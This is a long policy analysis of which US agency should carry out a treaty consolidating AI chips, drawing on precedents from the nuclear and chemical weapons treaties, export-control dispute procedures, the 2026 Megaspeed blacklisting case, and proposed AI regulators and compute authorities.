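Quarrels between agencies seem to explain only a small part of the delay. The Senate consented within about a month of Bush's public request, so the first and longest stage lasted mostly because presidents didn't press for consent. Congress then took nearly three years to pass the implementing act. Arms Control Today's *Bush Issues Directive on Additional Protocol* has the best account of the dispute that followed. A former State Department official told the magazine that the terms for inspections "grew more and more restrictive" as agencies drafted the regulations, mainly because of the Defense Department and the National Security Council. Commerce was reluctant to pay for preparing sites when it wasn't sure the protocol would take effect.

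Those disputes belong mainly to the last 25 months, a fifth of the total. Even that fifth probably overstates the effect of having several agencies, because a single lead agency would have had to protect the same military secrets. Some of the disputes may have started earlier, however, which would raise the figure. Defense worried most about sites shared by military and civilian facilities. Commercial data centres that also do military work would raise the same difficulty, and might run both kinds of work in the same room.

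In *22 USC 8111*, Congress requires the president to choose by executive order which "agency or agencies" will issue and enforce the rules. Bush's Executive Order 13458, *Implementation of the Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the United States* (White House, 2008), directed State, Defense, Commerce, Energy, the Attorney General and the NRC each to issue and enforce whatever regulations were necessary. Commerce obtains the warrants for locations covered by its own rules, and State sends Congress the notices that the act requires. The order gives no department the power to approve another's regulations.

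The chemical weapons act names the State Department, so only Congress could give its role to another department. Bush's order assigns the nuclear tasks, so a president could move one from Commerce to Energy with a new order. That flexibility would be useful in a chip programme, because the work would change so much after the first months. But a president could also use it to take the job away from an agency that had annoyed the big cloud companies. Bush's order also doesn't specify who decides when two agencies disagree.

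Not naming a lead agency didn't obviously save time, either. Bush issued his order 14 months after the act became law, while Clinton's chemical weapons order came eight months after its act. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because the Senate had also required the president to certify procedures for managing inspectors' access before the protocol could take effect. Still, they suggest that having each agency regulate its own sites mostly postpones the argument over which one leads.

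Two details of the nuclear legislation would be worth copying. First, it lets any agency the president designates survey a site for weaknesses that inspectors might expose, even if the agency previously lacked that power. A chip agency would want to do this at every large data centre before Chinese officials arrived. Second, it omits further limits on inspections that some senators proposed. Congress had been more willing to limit chemical weapons inspections, but this time the other senators refused because they feared other countries would impose the same limits in return.

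### The NRC since 2025

The NRC is no longer the well-staffed, independent regulator that might have been given the chip register a few years ago. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on the grounds that the NRC's structure and staffing didn't fit Congress's instruction not to restrict nuclear power unduly. The order required the commission to reorganise and cut staff in consultation with its team from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which advocates for advanced reactors, the NRC also had to rewrite its regulations in consultation with DOGE and the White House budget office, and propose the new rules by 23 February 2026. It was still publishing proposals in July.

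The NRC is still an independent commission by law. Ponangi and Lutz point out that the United States has also ratified a nuclear safety convention that requires an effective separation between regulating nuclear energy and promoting it. In practice, the White House now has a large say in the rules. Pillsbury, a law firm, thought the order showed "less deference to the NRC" than the 2024 statute that had set similar priorities, and noted that the Supreme Court had just let the president fire board members at two other independent agencies. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy, but *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that he also said soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster. Under a chip treaty, the commission would need the opposite attitude, because its task would be to hold back a technology that its owners are eager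 to use.

In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the rewrite. They asked Nieh which inspections and reviews the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make time for it. The NRC could hardly write chip regulations within 120 days while doing this work.

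The NRC also has fewer people to do the writing. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly to voluntary retirement. The commission expected to use about 2,280 full-time posts in fiscal 2026, so the loss is nearly a fifth of its workforce. In its second quarter it hired 10 people and lost 173. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that many senior executives and subject specialists had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

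In 2024 Congress gave the NRC special powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. Two years later the commission had given bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. A chip law with generous hiring rules might achieve just as little if the agency were busy reorganising. GAO's separate *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) adds that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations that GAO had ranked highest in May 2025. GAO still wants the NRC to deal urgently with several areas, including the security of radioactive sources, which is the part of its work most like keeping track of small chip owners.

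The division of work between the NRC and Energy has also changed. A second order in May 2025 directed Energy to approve at least three test reactors by 4 July 2026, and that August Energy chose 11 projects from ten private companies for a pilot programme. Ponangi and Lutz call the pace and scale unprecedented for the department. In June 2026 Energy's Idaho office approved a preliminary safety analysis for Oklo, a private developer (Nuclear News, 2026).

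When a developer seeks a commercial licence for a reactor design that Energy or Defense has already tested, the NRC is supposed to examine only the risks those departments haven't addressed. Under an agreement from October 2025, NRC staff can observe Energy's safety reviews and draw on its findings. This may well save duplicated work, but it also lets a private company go first to the department that promotes the technology and reach the regulator with part of the review already settled. If a chip law exempted the Energy Department's contractors as the Atomic Energy Act does, a cloud company might be able to choose its own overseer by signing a research contract.

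## What happens when the agencies disagree?

Export controls already cover AI chips, and they include a written procedure for resolving disputes between departments. A company that wants to sell advanced chips to China, for instance, needs a licence from the Commerce Department. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can object. The procedure sets a deadline for resolving every licence dispute. It is much weaker when other departments want Commerce to act and Commerce does not want to, as a dispute over the Singapore company Megaspeed showed in November 2026.

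### Ninety days for a licence

*Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) let State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency review any export licence application that Commerce receives. (Congress merged the arms control agency into State in 1999.) The order sets a time limit for each step, and the limits total 90 days.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and sends it to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
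| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that objects may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department that objects may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department that still objects may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

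A department that misses its 30-day limit counts as having no objection, so it can't block an application by failing to respond. On the Operating Committee, working-level officials from the four departments give their views, but the chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, decides alone. For some satellites and jet-engine technology, a majority of the committee decides instead. The advisory committee is made up of assistant secretaries, and the review board is made up of cabinet secretaries. Commerce chairs both, and both decide by majority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies attend without a vote.

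Commerce starts the timed review and picks the official who makes the first ruling, which stands if nobody appeals. A Senate-confirmed official must sign any appeal, so a desk officer at Defense who objects to a sale has to persuade a political appointee to pursue it. At higher levels, the other departments can outvote Commerce three to one. Votes can also tie, because merging the arms control agency into State left an even number of voters. If a dispute reaches the president, there is no deadline for a decision.

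Ninety days would be too slow for chip consolidation. It is three-quarters of the 120 days in MIRI's draft, and the 90-day clock stops for some delays, such as waiting for missing information from the applicant. In 90 days, an undeclared set of 16 H100s could do about twelve times the amount of computing at which monitoring of training runs begins under the draft. The steps would have to take days rather than weeks.

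Delay over an export licence is relatively safe, because the chips stay where they are while the departments argue and the exporter loses only a little money. Delay is riskier when the departments are deciding whether to add a company to the government's trade blacklist, since the company may be able to keep buying chips until it is listed.

### Outvoting Commerce and making it act

The Entity List names foreign companies and people who can receive American goods only under licence. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains that the act lets Commerce restrict exports to anyone on a list of threats to national security and foreign policy, and change its rules without advance notice or public comment. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes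 on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury.

Under Commerce's export regulations, any committee member can propose a company. Adding a company takes a majority vote, and removing one takes a unanimous vote. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the same two higher committees that hear licence disputes, and then to the president.

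The other departments can formally outvote Commerce, but the vote doesn't affect suppliers until Commerce issues a rule in the Federal Register. Until then, the company can go on buying. The 30 days don't start until the chair, a Commerce official, circulates the proposal, and the regulations set no deadline for publishing the result. Another department can appeal a decision it dislikes, but it is harder to appeal a delay in making one.

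Chip consolidation would work more like the blacklist than licensing. Owners would keep their chips until an official ordered otherwise, so if the lead agency did nothing, an unregistered cluster would keep running. Giving other departments a vote would fix this only if the vote itself changed what the owner had to do.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed leases AI computing power to other companies and was among Nvidia's largest buyers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). The Department of Justice (2026) published the official timeline on 17 November in a joint statement with Commerce. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips found suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.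 That month, BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The largest reported figure comes from The Information, which said that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeats that report and several others about Commerce's conduct. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and on 12 November 2026 that it took its duties under American export law "extremely seriously".

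The reasons for the handover to Justice are in dispute. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that Commerce's investigation stalled after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators in August 2025. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarises the Times account, in which Teter said he had the approval of senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials replied that those senior officials had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia or to interfere. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from Justice. The joint statement presents the handover as the next step after the site visit, though *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) notes that some reports said it was meant to keep the investigation from being tainted. These accounts could all be partly true, since Justice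 might have stepped in because Teter contacted the investigators.

The case became a public scandal when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, after news of an affair with Alice Huang. The Times reported that American intelligence suspects her of being a Chinese spy. Justice had reached no finding on that by mid-November, and Beijing denies it, according to 黃. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

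The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months". "Commerce has the pen," he added (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*), and told the interviewer to ask Commerce about its "internal processes". He also said that President Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the H100. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, call Bessent's remarks an unusually public rebuke. Commerce did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

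Bessent's count of departments doesn't show who would have won a vote, because it includes the Trade Representative, who has no seat on the committee. If Treasury sat on this case, the other three departments (Treasury, State and Defense) had three of the five votes, which is enough to win. If it didn't, State and Defense had two of four votes and needed Energy, whose view Bessent left out. He also didn't say whether the committee had voted. Commerce may have lost a vote and not acted on the result, or its opponents may never have forced a vote.

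Commerce replied four days later with the joint statement, which avoided the question of the blacklist. The statement defended the criminal investigation, praised the excellent work of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department and pointed to seventeen people charged with chip smuggling in six other investigations. It also said that penalties in export cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. Those figures are some evidence that Commerce had not given up on enforcement, but they don't explain why Megaspeed was still not on the blacklist.

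Other accounts are harsher. Axios reported that Lutnick spent months "undoing" efforts to hold Megaspeed to account. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) relies on former officials who describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Officials who left on bad terms are not neutral, though they are often the only ones free to talk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) includes a letter in which Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argues that suspending the investigation let Megaspeed keep acquiring advanced chips. Her claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales ban of June 2025, unless some sales got through despite the ban or Megaspeed found other suppliers.

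Another, less personal explanation for the delay is that Commerce was following White House policy. According to the Times, Lutnick argued to White House officials that tighter controls would stoke the trade war with China. The freeze also went well beyond Megaspeed. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 firms, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Commerce suspended for a year a rule that would have automatically extended the controls to affiliates of listed companies, and later prolonged the suspension until January 2027. The batch of listings that finally included Megaspeed was the first since October 2025. The breadth and length of the freeze suggest that the White House at least tolerated it. If so, Bessent was partly blaming Commerce for following a policy that the president had not yet changed.

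The listing came on 23 November, ten days after Bessent's interview. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It requires a licence for everything covered by American export rules, and officials must presume that they will refuse applications. The listing is based on a "significant risk" of diversion, not a finding that any took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips and promises to contest the listing. Bot Mutiny had found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed by 24 November. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

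Commerce could have taken this step much earlier on the same legal basis, because the act requires neither proof nor a comment period. The ten days suggest that paperwork did not cause the delay.

### A Commerce rule from Treasury's hand

The departments were also arguing about Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of buying them. The Times reported that when officials approached Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent, Lutnick's deputy Jeff Kessler said that Lutnick had concerns. Here the White House did more than arbitrate. On 15 November, BIS released a rule on remote access that was, in the words of its own press release, "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The release is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote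 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order has agencies write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, so the title has nothing to do with superintelligence in MIRI's sense.)

Agencies don't usually say publicly that someone else wrote their rules. The wording may have been intended to credit the president's team or to distance Commerce from a policy it had resisted.

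The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so this is roughly 760 H100s, nearly fifty times the threshold in MIRI's draft. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

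Treasury wrote the rule, but its control ended when the rule came out. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is in Commerce's name. Commerce takes the licence applications, judges them case by case and can add countries after consulting either State or the national security adviser. Treasury has no vote in the licence procedure, so it would have no formal way to object if Commerce approved applications generously. A president who asks a second department to draft chip rules would also need to give it a part in applying them.

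Commerce has also shown how a lead agency can undo a rule without repealing it. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the previous administration's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The scheme stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, and Morrison Foerster describes confusion in the meantime about which parts still applied. If a lead agency sent mixed signals like that, a chip owner facing a 120-day deadline would be tempted to wait.

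### The case for sharing power

Legal scholars have doubts about putting everything in one agency, which a government might prefer given this record. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi note that Congress often gives several agencies parts of the same problem, which can waste effort and leave nobody clearly accountable. But they think that merging agencies is often impractical and that coordination can fix much of the trouble, through duties to consult, written agreements, joint rules and White House supervision. Coordination does take staff time, and it can slow agencies down.

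One of their main examples is the joint rule on cars that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department issued in 2010. The first agency had authority over greenhouse gases and the second over fuel economy, and the rule gave carmakers a single set of standards. The agencies cooperated well, but the final rule still came almost eleven months after President Obama announced the plan, even though he had settled the main terms with the industry before the announcement. A chip programme would have about a third of that time.

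Jacob Gersen, in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), goes further and suggests that Congress might want overlap. If two agencies can act on the same matter, each has a reason to build up its knowledge, and Congress has some protection against one of them straying from what the law requires. But both agencies may do the same work, or each may wait for the other to act. Gersen contrasts overlap with "underlap", where the statutes assign part of a problem to no agency.

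Five departments could not agree about Megaspeed, but only one of them could blacklist it, so the case is weak evidence against sharing authority. Treasury, State and Defense had opinions and perhaps votes, but none of them could publish a listing. As a result, they got none of the benefits that Gersen describes, and two cabinet secretaries blamed each other in public. Justice did have power of its own, and its investigation went ahead while the listing was stuck. But it couldn't move quickly, because a prosecutor needs proof of a crime, while the blacklist requires only a risk.

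A single agency with no rivals would not necessarily have done better. If Commerce had held all the authority over chips in 2026, nobody in the cabinet would have been in a position to complain. But sharing authority slows the start of a programme, when agencies have to write the rules. State and Commerce needed about six months in 1999 just to settle their roles under the chemical weapons treaty. Overlap is probably most useful after the rules exist, when agencies are deciding whether to enforce them against a particular owner.

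### Ways to move a reluctant agency

Congress has already begun work on deadlines. In June 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced the Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act, S. 4840, to speed up changes to the Entity List. According to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026), the committee would have to vote on each proposal within 30 days unless it unanimously suspended the vote, and every member would have an equal voice. Representative Ann Wagner had introduced a companion bill in the House in March. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

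The bill would be a modest change, since Commerce's regulations already have a 30-day limit with almost the same exception. Putting the limit in a statute would help somewhat, because Commerce couldn't rewrite it. But a deadline for voting doesn't require anyone to publish the result. To address the problem Bessent described, the time limit would have to start when a department submits its proposal, and the listing would have to take effect by a fixed date after the vote.

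A stronger version would add a default outcome, so that a proposed listing took effect on day 30 unless a majority voted it down. Licensing already has a mild default of this kind, under which a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. But with more than 100 companies waiting in June, an automatic listing rule could have blacklisted them all in a month, in the middle of trade talks and regardless of the evidence against each one.

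A default could be gentler for chips, because the government would have options between blacklisting and doing nothing. If the FBI reported an undeclared cluster in a warehouse and the lead agency didn't respond within three days, the law could freeze the hardware for 14 days, during which nobody could run, move or sell it. If servers lose their value evenly over four years, the freeze would cost the owner of a $500,000 cluster about $5,000, and the owner of a 10,000-chip site about $3 million. The government could afford to repay either owner if the report turned out to be wrong, whereas automatic confiscation would be much harder to reverse.

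Another remedy is to let a second agency act alone. Under the Clean Water Act, the Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to fill wetlands, but the Environmental Protection Agency can block the use of a site even if the Corps disagrees. The EPA had done so only 14 times in the half century or so to 2023, though the power presumably shapes many decisions without being used. The equivalent for chips would let Energy or the FBI seal a suspicious cluster. This right would be best limited to temporary measures, because if two agencies could issue permanent orders, owners would get contradictory ones, and the treaty's technical body might receive two American registers that didn't match.

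The chemical weapons rules instead remove discretion by requiring State to open a penalty case if Commerce asks and the case is lawful. A chip law could likewise require the lead agency to register any cluster that another department had documented as exceeding the treaty threshold. This works for questions that can be settled by counting, such as whether a room holds more than 16 H100s, but much less well for judgements about risk, such as the Megaspeed listing.

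Majority votes are useful for those harder judgements, such as whether two companies that share a building are really running one cluster. They let departments with different information correct each other. They also give a say to departments that won't have to carry out the decision or answer for it. An odd number of voters would avoid ties. The vote should bind owners by itself, and whoever chairs the interagency group should sign the decision.

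White House arbitration worked fastest of all in November 2026. The chip rule came out two days after Bessent's interview, and the listing came eight days after that. But the dispute had already gone on for months, and it took the resignation of the head of the world's biggest chip company to force a decision. A president would also often have diplomatic reasons to speed up or bury a case. Trump was due to travel to China that same week for a summit of Pacific leaders, and China would be the other founding party to MIRI's agreement. A president can settle a few large disputes between cabinet secretaries, but a search that extended to university server rooms would produce far more.

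## What would a new compute authority look like?

Treasury, State and Defense could complain about Commerce's handling of Megaspeed, but none of them could act in its place. One remedy is to move responsibility for AI chips from all the existing departments to a new compute authority. Members of Congress proposed several new AI regulators in 2026. Under the leading bills, the regulator would oversee the companies that build AI models, but none of these bills would put chips in government custody.

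### The regulators Congress is considering

The three leading proposals would each place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations would do the checking. The earlier version, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, shows how easily Congress can overlook the office that would implement a law. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill created its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in one line of the definitions. That official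 would have had 180 days to write rules on half a dozen subjects, with no authorised budget and no special power to hire. A previous draft had offered $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The criticism applies to the July text, not the revision, but the same mistake in a chip law would be worse. A model regulator without funding could still read the reports that companies send in, but a chip authority would need money just to transport the chips.

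The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the full text to 2 December. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also introduce civil penalties, and emergency orders against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to a release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue those orders almost at once. Most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

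One clause in the SAFE draft comes close to covering chips. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's existing AI-testing office, limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include computing power. CAISI could then cap how much computing a company uses on a model, though it would have to rely on the company's own count of its chips.

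Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the Trump administration already does roughly this without a statute.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would give the department 90 days to set up a testing programme and impose fines of at least $1 million a day on anyone who deployed an advanced system without taking part. It would also require the department to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

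| Proposal | Home | Main power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce | Block dangerous models, relying on outside verifiers | The July version gave 180 days for the rules |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Approve models before release | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce | Test models, set standards, limit the pace of development | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
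| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Compulsory testing before deployment | Programme due 90 days after enactment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Order companies to take emergency action | Introduced July 2026 |
| Sanders bill | New Cabinet department | Ban superintelligence and police the industry | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |

The last two rows show how widely opinions differ on which agency should be in charge. Under the bill described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before acting. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the closest in purpose to MIRI's draft treaty, would permanently ban superintelligence and have a Department of Artificial Intelligence enforce the ban, according to *Sanders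 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

The AI company Anthropic circulated a draft bill that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, and only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

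In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks that considered placing oversight in Commerce, Energy, an interagency body or a new agency, but did not choose among them. Unlike most of the 2026 bills, the framework covered hardware. It would have required firms that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power to report it and check their customers. When the senators turned the framework into a bill that December, they chose an office in Commerce.

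### The White House's SI Force

President Trump announced a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force" (SI Force), on 4 October 2026, the week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection.

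Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the SI Force's job as coordinating federal AI policy and dealing with industry and public groups. The group adopted a charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. MIRI's draft happens to set a 120-day deadline for chip consolidation too.

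The group has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but it has little legal power to require this. A president can form a task force without Congress, but he can't give it powers that Congress hasn't already given to someone. Each member brings only the powers of their own office. Treasury can impose sanctions and the FTC can demand documents, while the Director of National Intelligence oversees spy agencies and does not regulate American business.

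A large AI company may well obey anyway, because it needs the government's goodwill. The owner of forty servers in a warehouse has less to lose, and could sue if officials tried to seize them. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman give back the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because no statute allowed the seizure. The SI Force could serve as the interagency group for a chip programme, with members senior enough to overrule a reluctant department, but it would need an act of Congress to be the lead agency.

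### What custody of chips would add

The FRONTIER Act shows how much regulating models differs from controlling chips. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. A set of 16 H100s would need about 200 years to train a model that meets this definition, so the Act's regulator would never deal with its owner. Under the treaty, the owner of a set just above that size would have to register.

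A model regulator also works through the developer. It asks for test results, grants or refuses approval, and issues orders that the developer carries out. To do this, it must know who is training what. A government with custody of the hardware would have less need to know, because it could prevent large training runs by shutting off the chips.

Custody could mean only monitoring the chips and approving transfers, as MIRI's draft allows for large private data centres, or the authority could buy the chips and rent out time on them. Either way, it would take on duties that no model regulator has. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, a coolant leak in a 10,000-chip hall could ruin more than $300 million of equipment, and the owner would want to establish who was at fault. The authority would also have to keep hospitals' and banks' ordinary computing jobs running while it moved their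 servers.

Model regulation would still be needed, because a company could use properly registered chips to misuse a model it had already trained. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE regulators could all exist alongside a compute authority. They and the authority would need to share information, because a developer's application for approval is a good check on its chip declaration.

### Four forms

The quickest form to set up is a bureau inside a department, as the three leading bills propose. A new statute would give the bureau the power to register domestic chips and order them moved, which no agency has now. The department could provide everything else on the first day, including lawyers, a payroll and secure offices. The drawback, as the Megaspeed case showed, is that the bureau chief would still need the secretary's permission to act, and the secretary may also be weighing trade talks.

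An agency outside the departments, with one head who answers to the president, would remove that layer. The Environmental Protection Agency works this way. President Nixon created it by sending Congress a reorganisation plan in July 1970, and it opened that December with staff from other agencies. Congress let that reorganisation power lapse in 1984, so a president would now need a statute to create such an agency. A single administrator could write the rules, keep the register and move the chips without negotiating with another department. State and Commerce had to negotiate with each other over the chemical weapons treaty.

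A multi-member commission, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), decides by vote. Its members usually serve fixed, staggered terms and come from both parties, which should keep policy steadier than a single appointee would. That steadiness would help in a halt that could last decades. But votes take time, and a commission with too many empty seats can't vote at all. Some deadlines in MIRI's draft are only days long, so the commissioners would have to delegate many decisions to their chair or a general manager.

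The fourth form is a government corporation, a publicly owned company with a mission set by law. The best-known American example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has run dams and power stations since 1933. Depending on its charter, a corporation can borrow, pay market salaries and keep what it earns. It could buy a university's servers and sell computing time back to the physicists who used them, which a regulator could not easily do. A thousand 16-chip clusters would cost around $500 million, but a million H100-equivalents would cost about $31 billion, which is a reason to leave the large sites in private hands.

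A corporation also acquires commercial interests. Congress set up the United States Enrichment Corporation in 1992 to run the government's uranium enrichment plants, and the corporation also became the American agent for buying diluted uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. The Russian fuel competed with the output of the corporation's own plants, so the disarmament deal depended on a company with a business reason to buy slowly. The government sold the company to private investors in 1998. A compute corporation that depended on rental income would have a similar reason to resist destroying old chips, or to interpret the treaty generously when judging which of its customers' jobs are allowed.

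### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has once before put a strategic technology under a single body that both owned and regulated it. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian commissioners, and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country. The act required just compensation for anyone who lost property. The commission took over from the Army's Manhattan Project on 1 January 1947.

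Five months is fast, though still longer than 120 days. The AEC managed it because it inherited a working organisation, with about 4,000 government employees and nearly 38,000 contractor staff. Taking title was also easy, because the government had made practically all the existing enriched uranium and plutonium and so mostly owned it already. But private companies own most AI chips, so the compensation clause, which hardly mattered in 1946, would be the most expensive part of a chip law.

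In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence, but the Atomic Energy Commission kept title to the fuel and leased it to them. Private ownership of the fuel became legal only in 1964. Until then, power companies ran their own plants on government fuel and had to account for it. This is probably the most useful part of the precedent. A compute authority could hold title to the chips, or only to the most powerful ones, while cloud companies went on operating the data centres and serving their customers. A company that wanted to move a leased server would need the authority's consent as owner, which is simpler to enforce than a rule about the company's own property.

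The lease system ended because Congress and the AEC wanted a normal commercial industry, and government ownership of the fuel hindered that. A chip authority would face the same pressure from the start, and the companies applying it would be richer.

The 1954 act also gave the AEC two conflicting jobs, encouraging nuclear power and protecting the public from it, and that conflict eventually destroyed the commission. By the early 1970s critics thought the AEC was putting promotion ahead of safety. A federal appeals court found in 1971 that the AEC was shirking its duties under environmental law. At hearings on emergency cooling systems the following year, some of the commission's own safety experts aired doubts that their superiors had played down. Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974. The regulatory staff became the NRC, which opened in January 1975, and the research and weapons work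 went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

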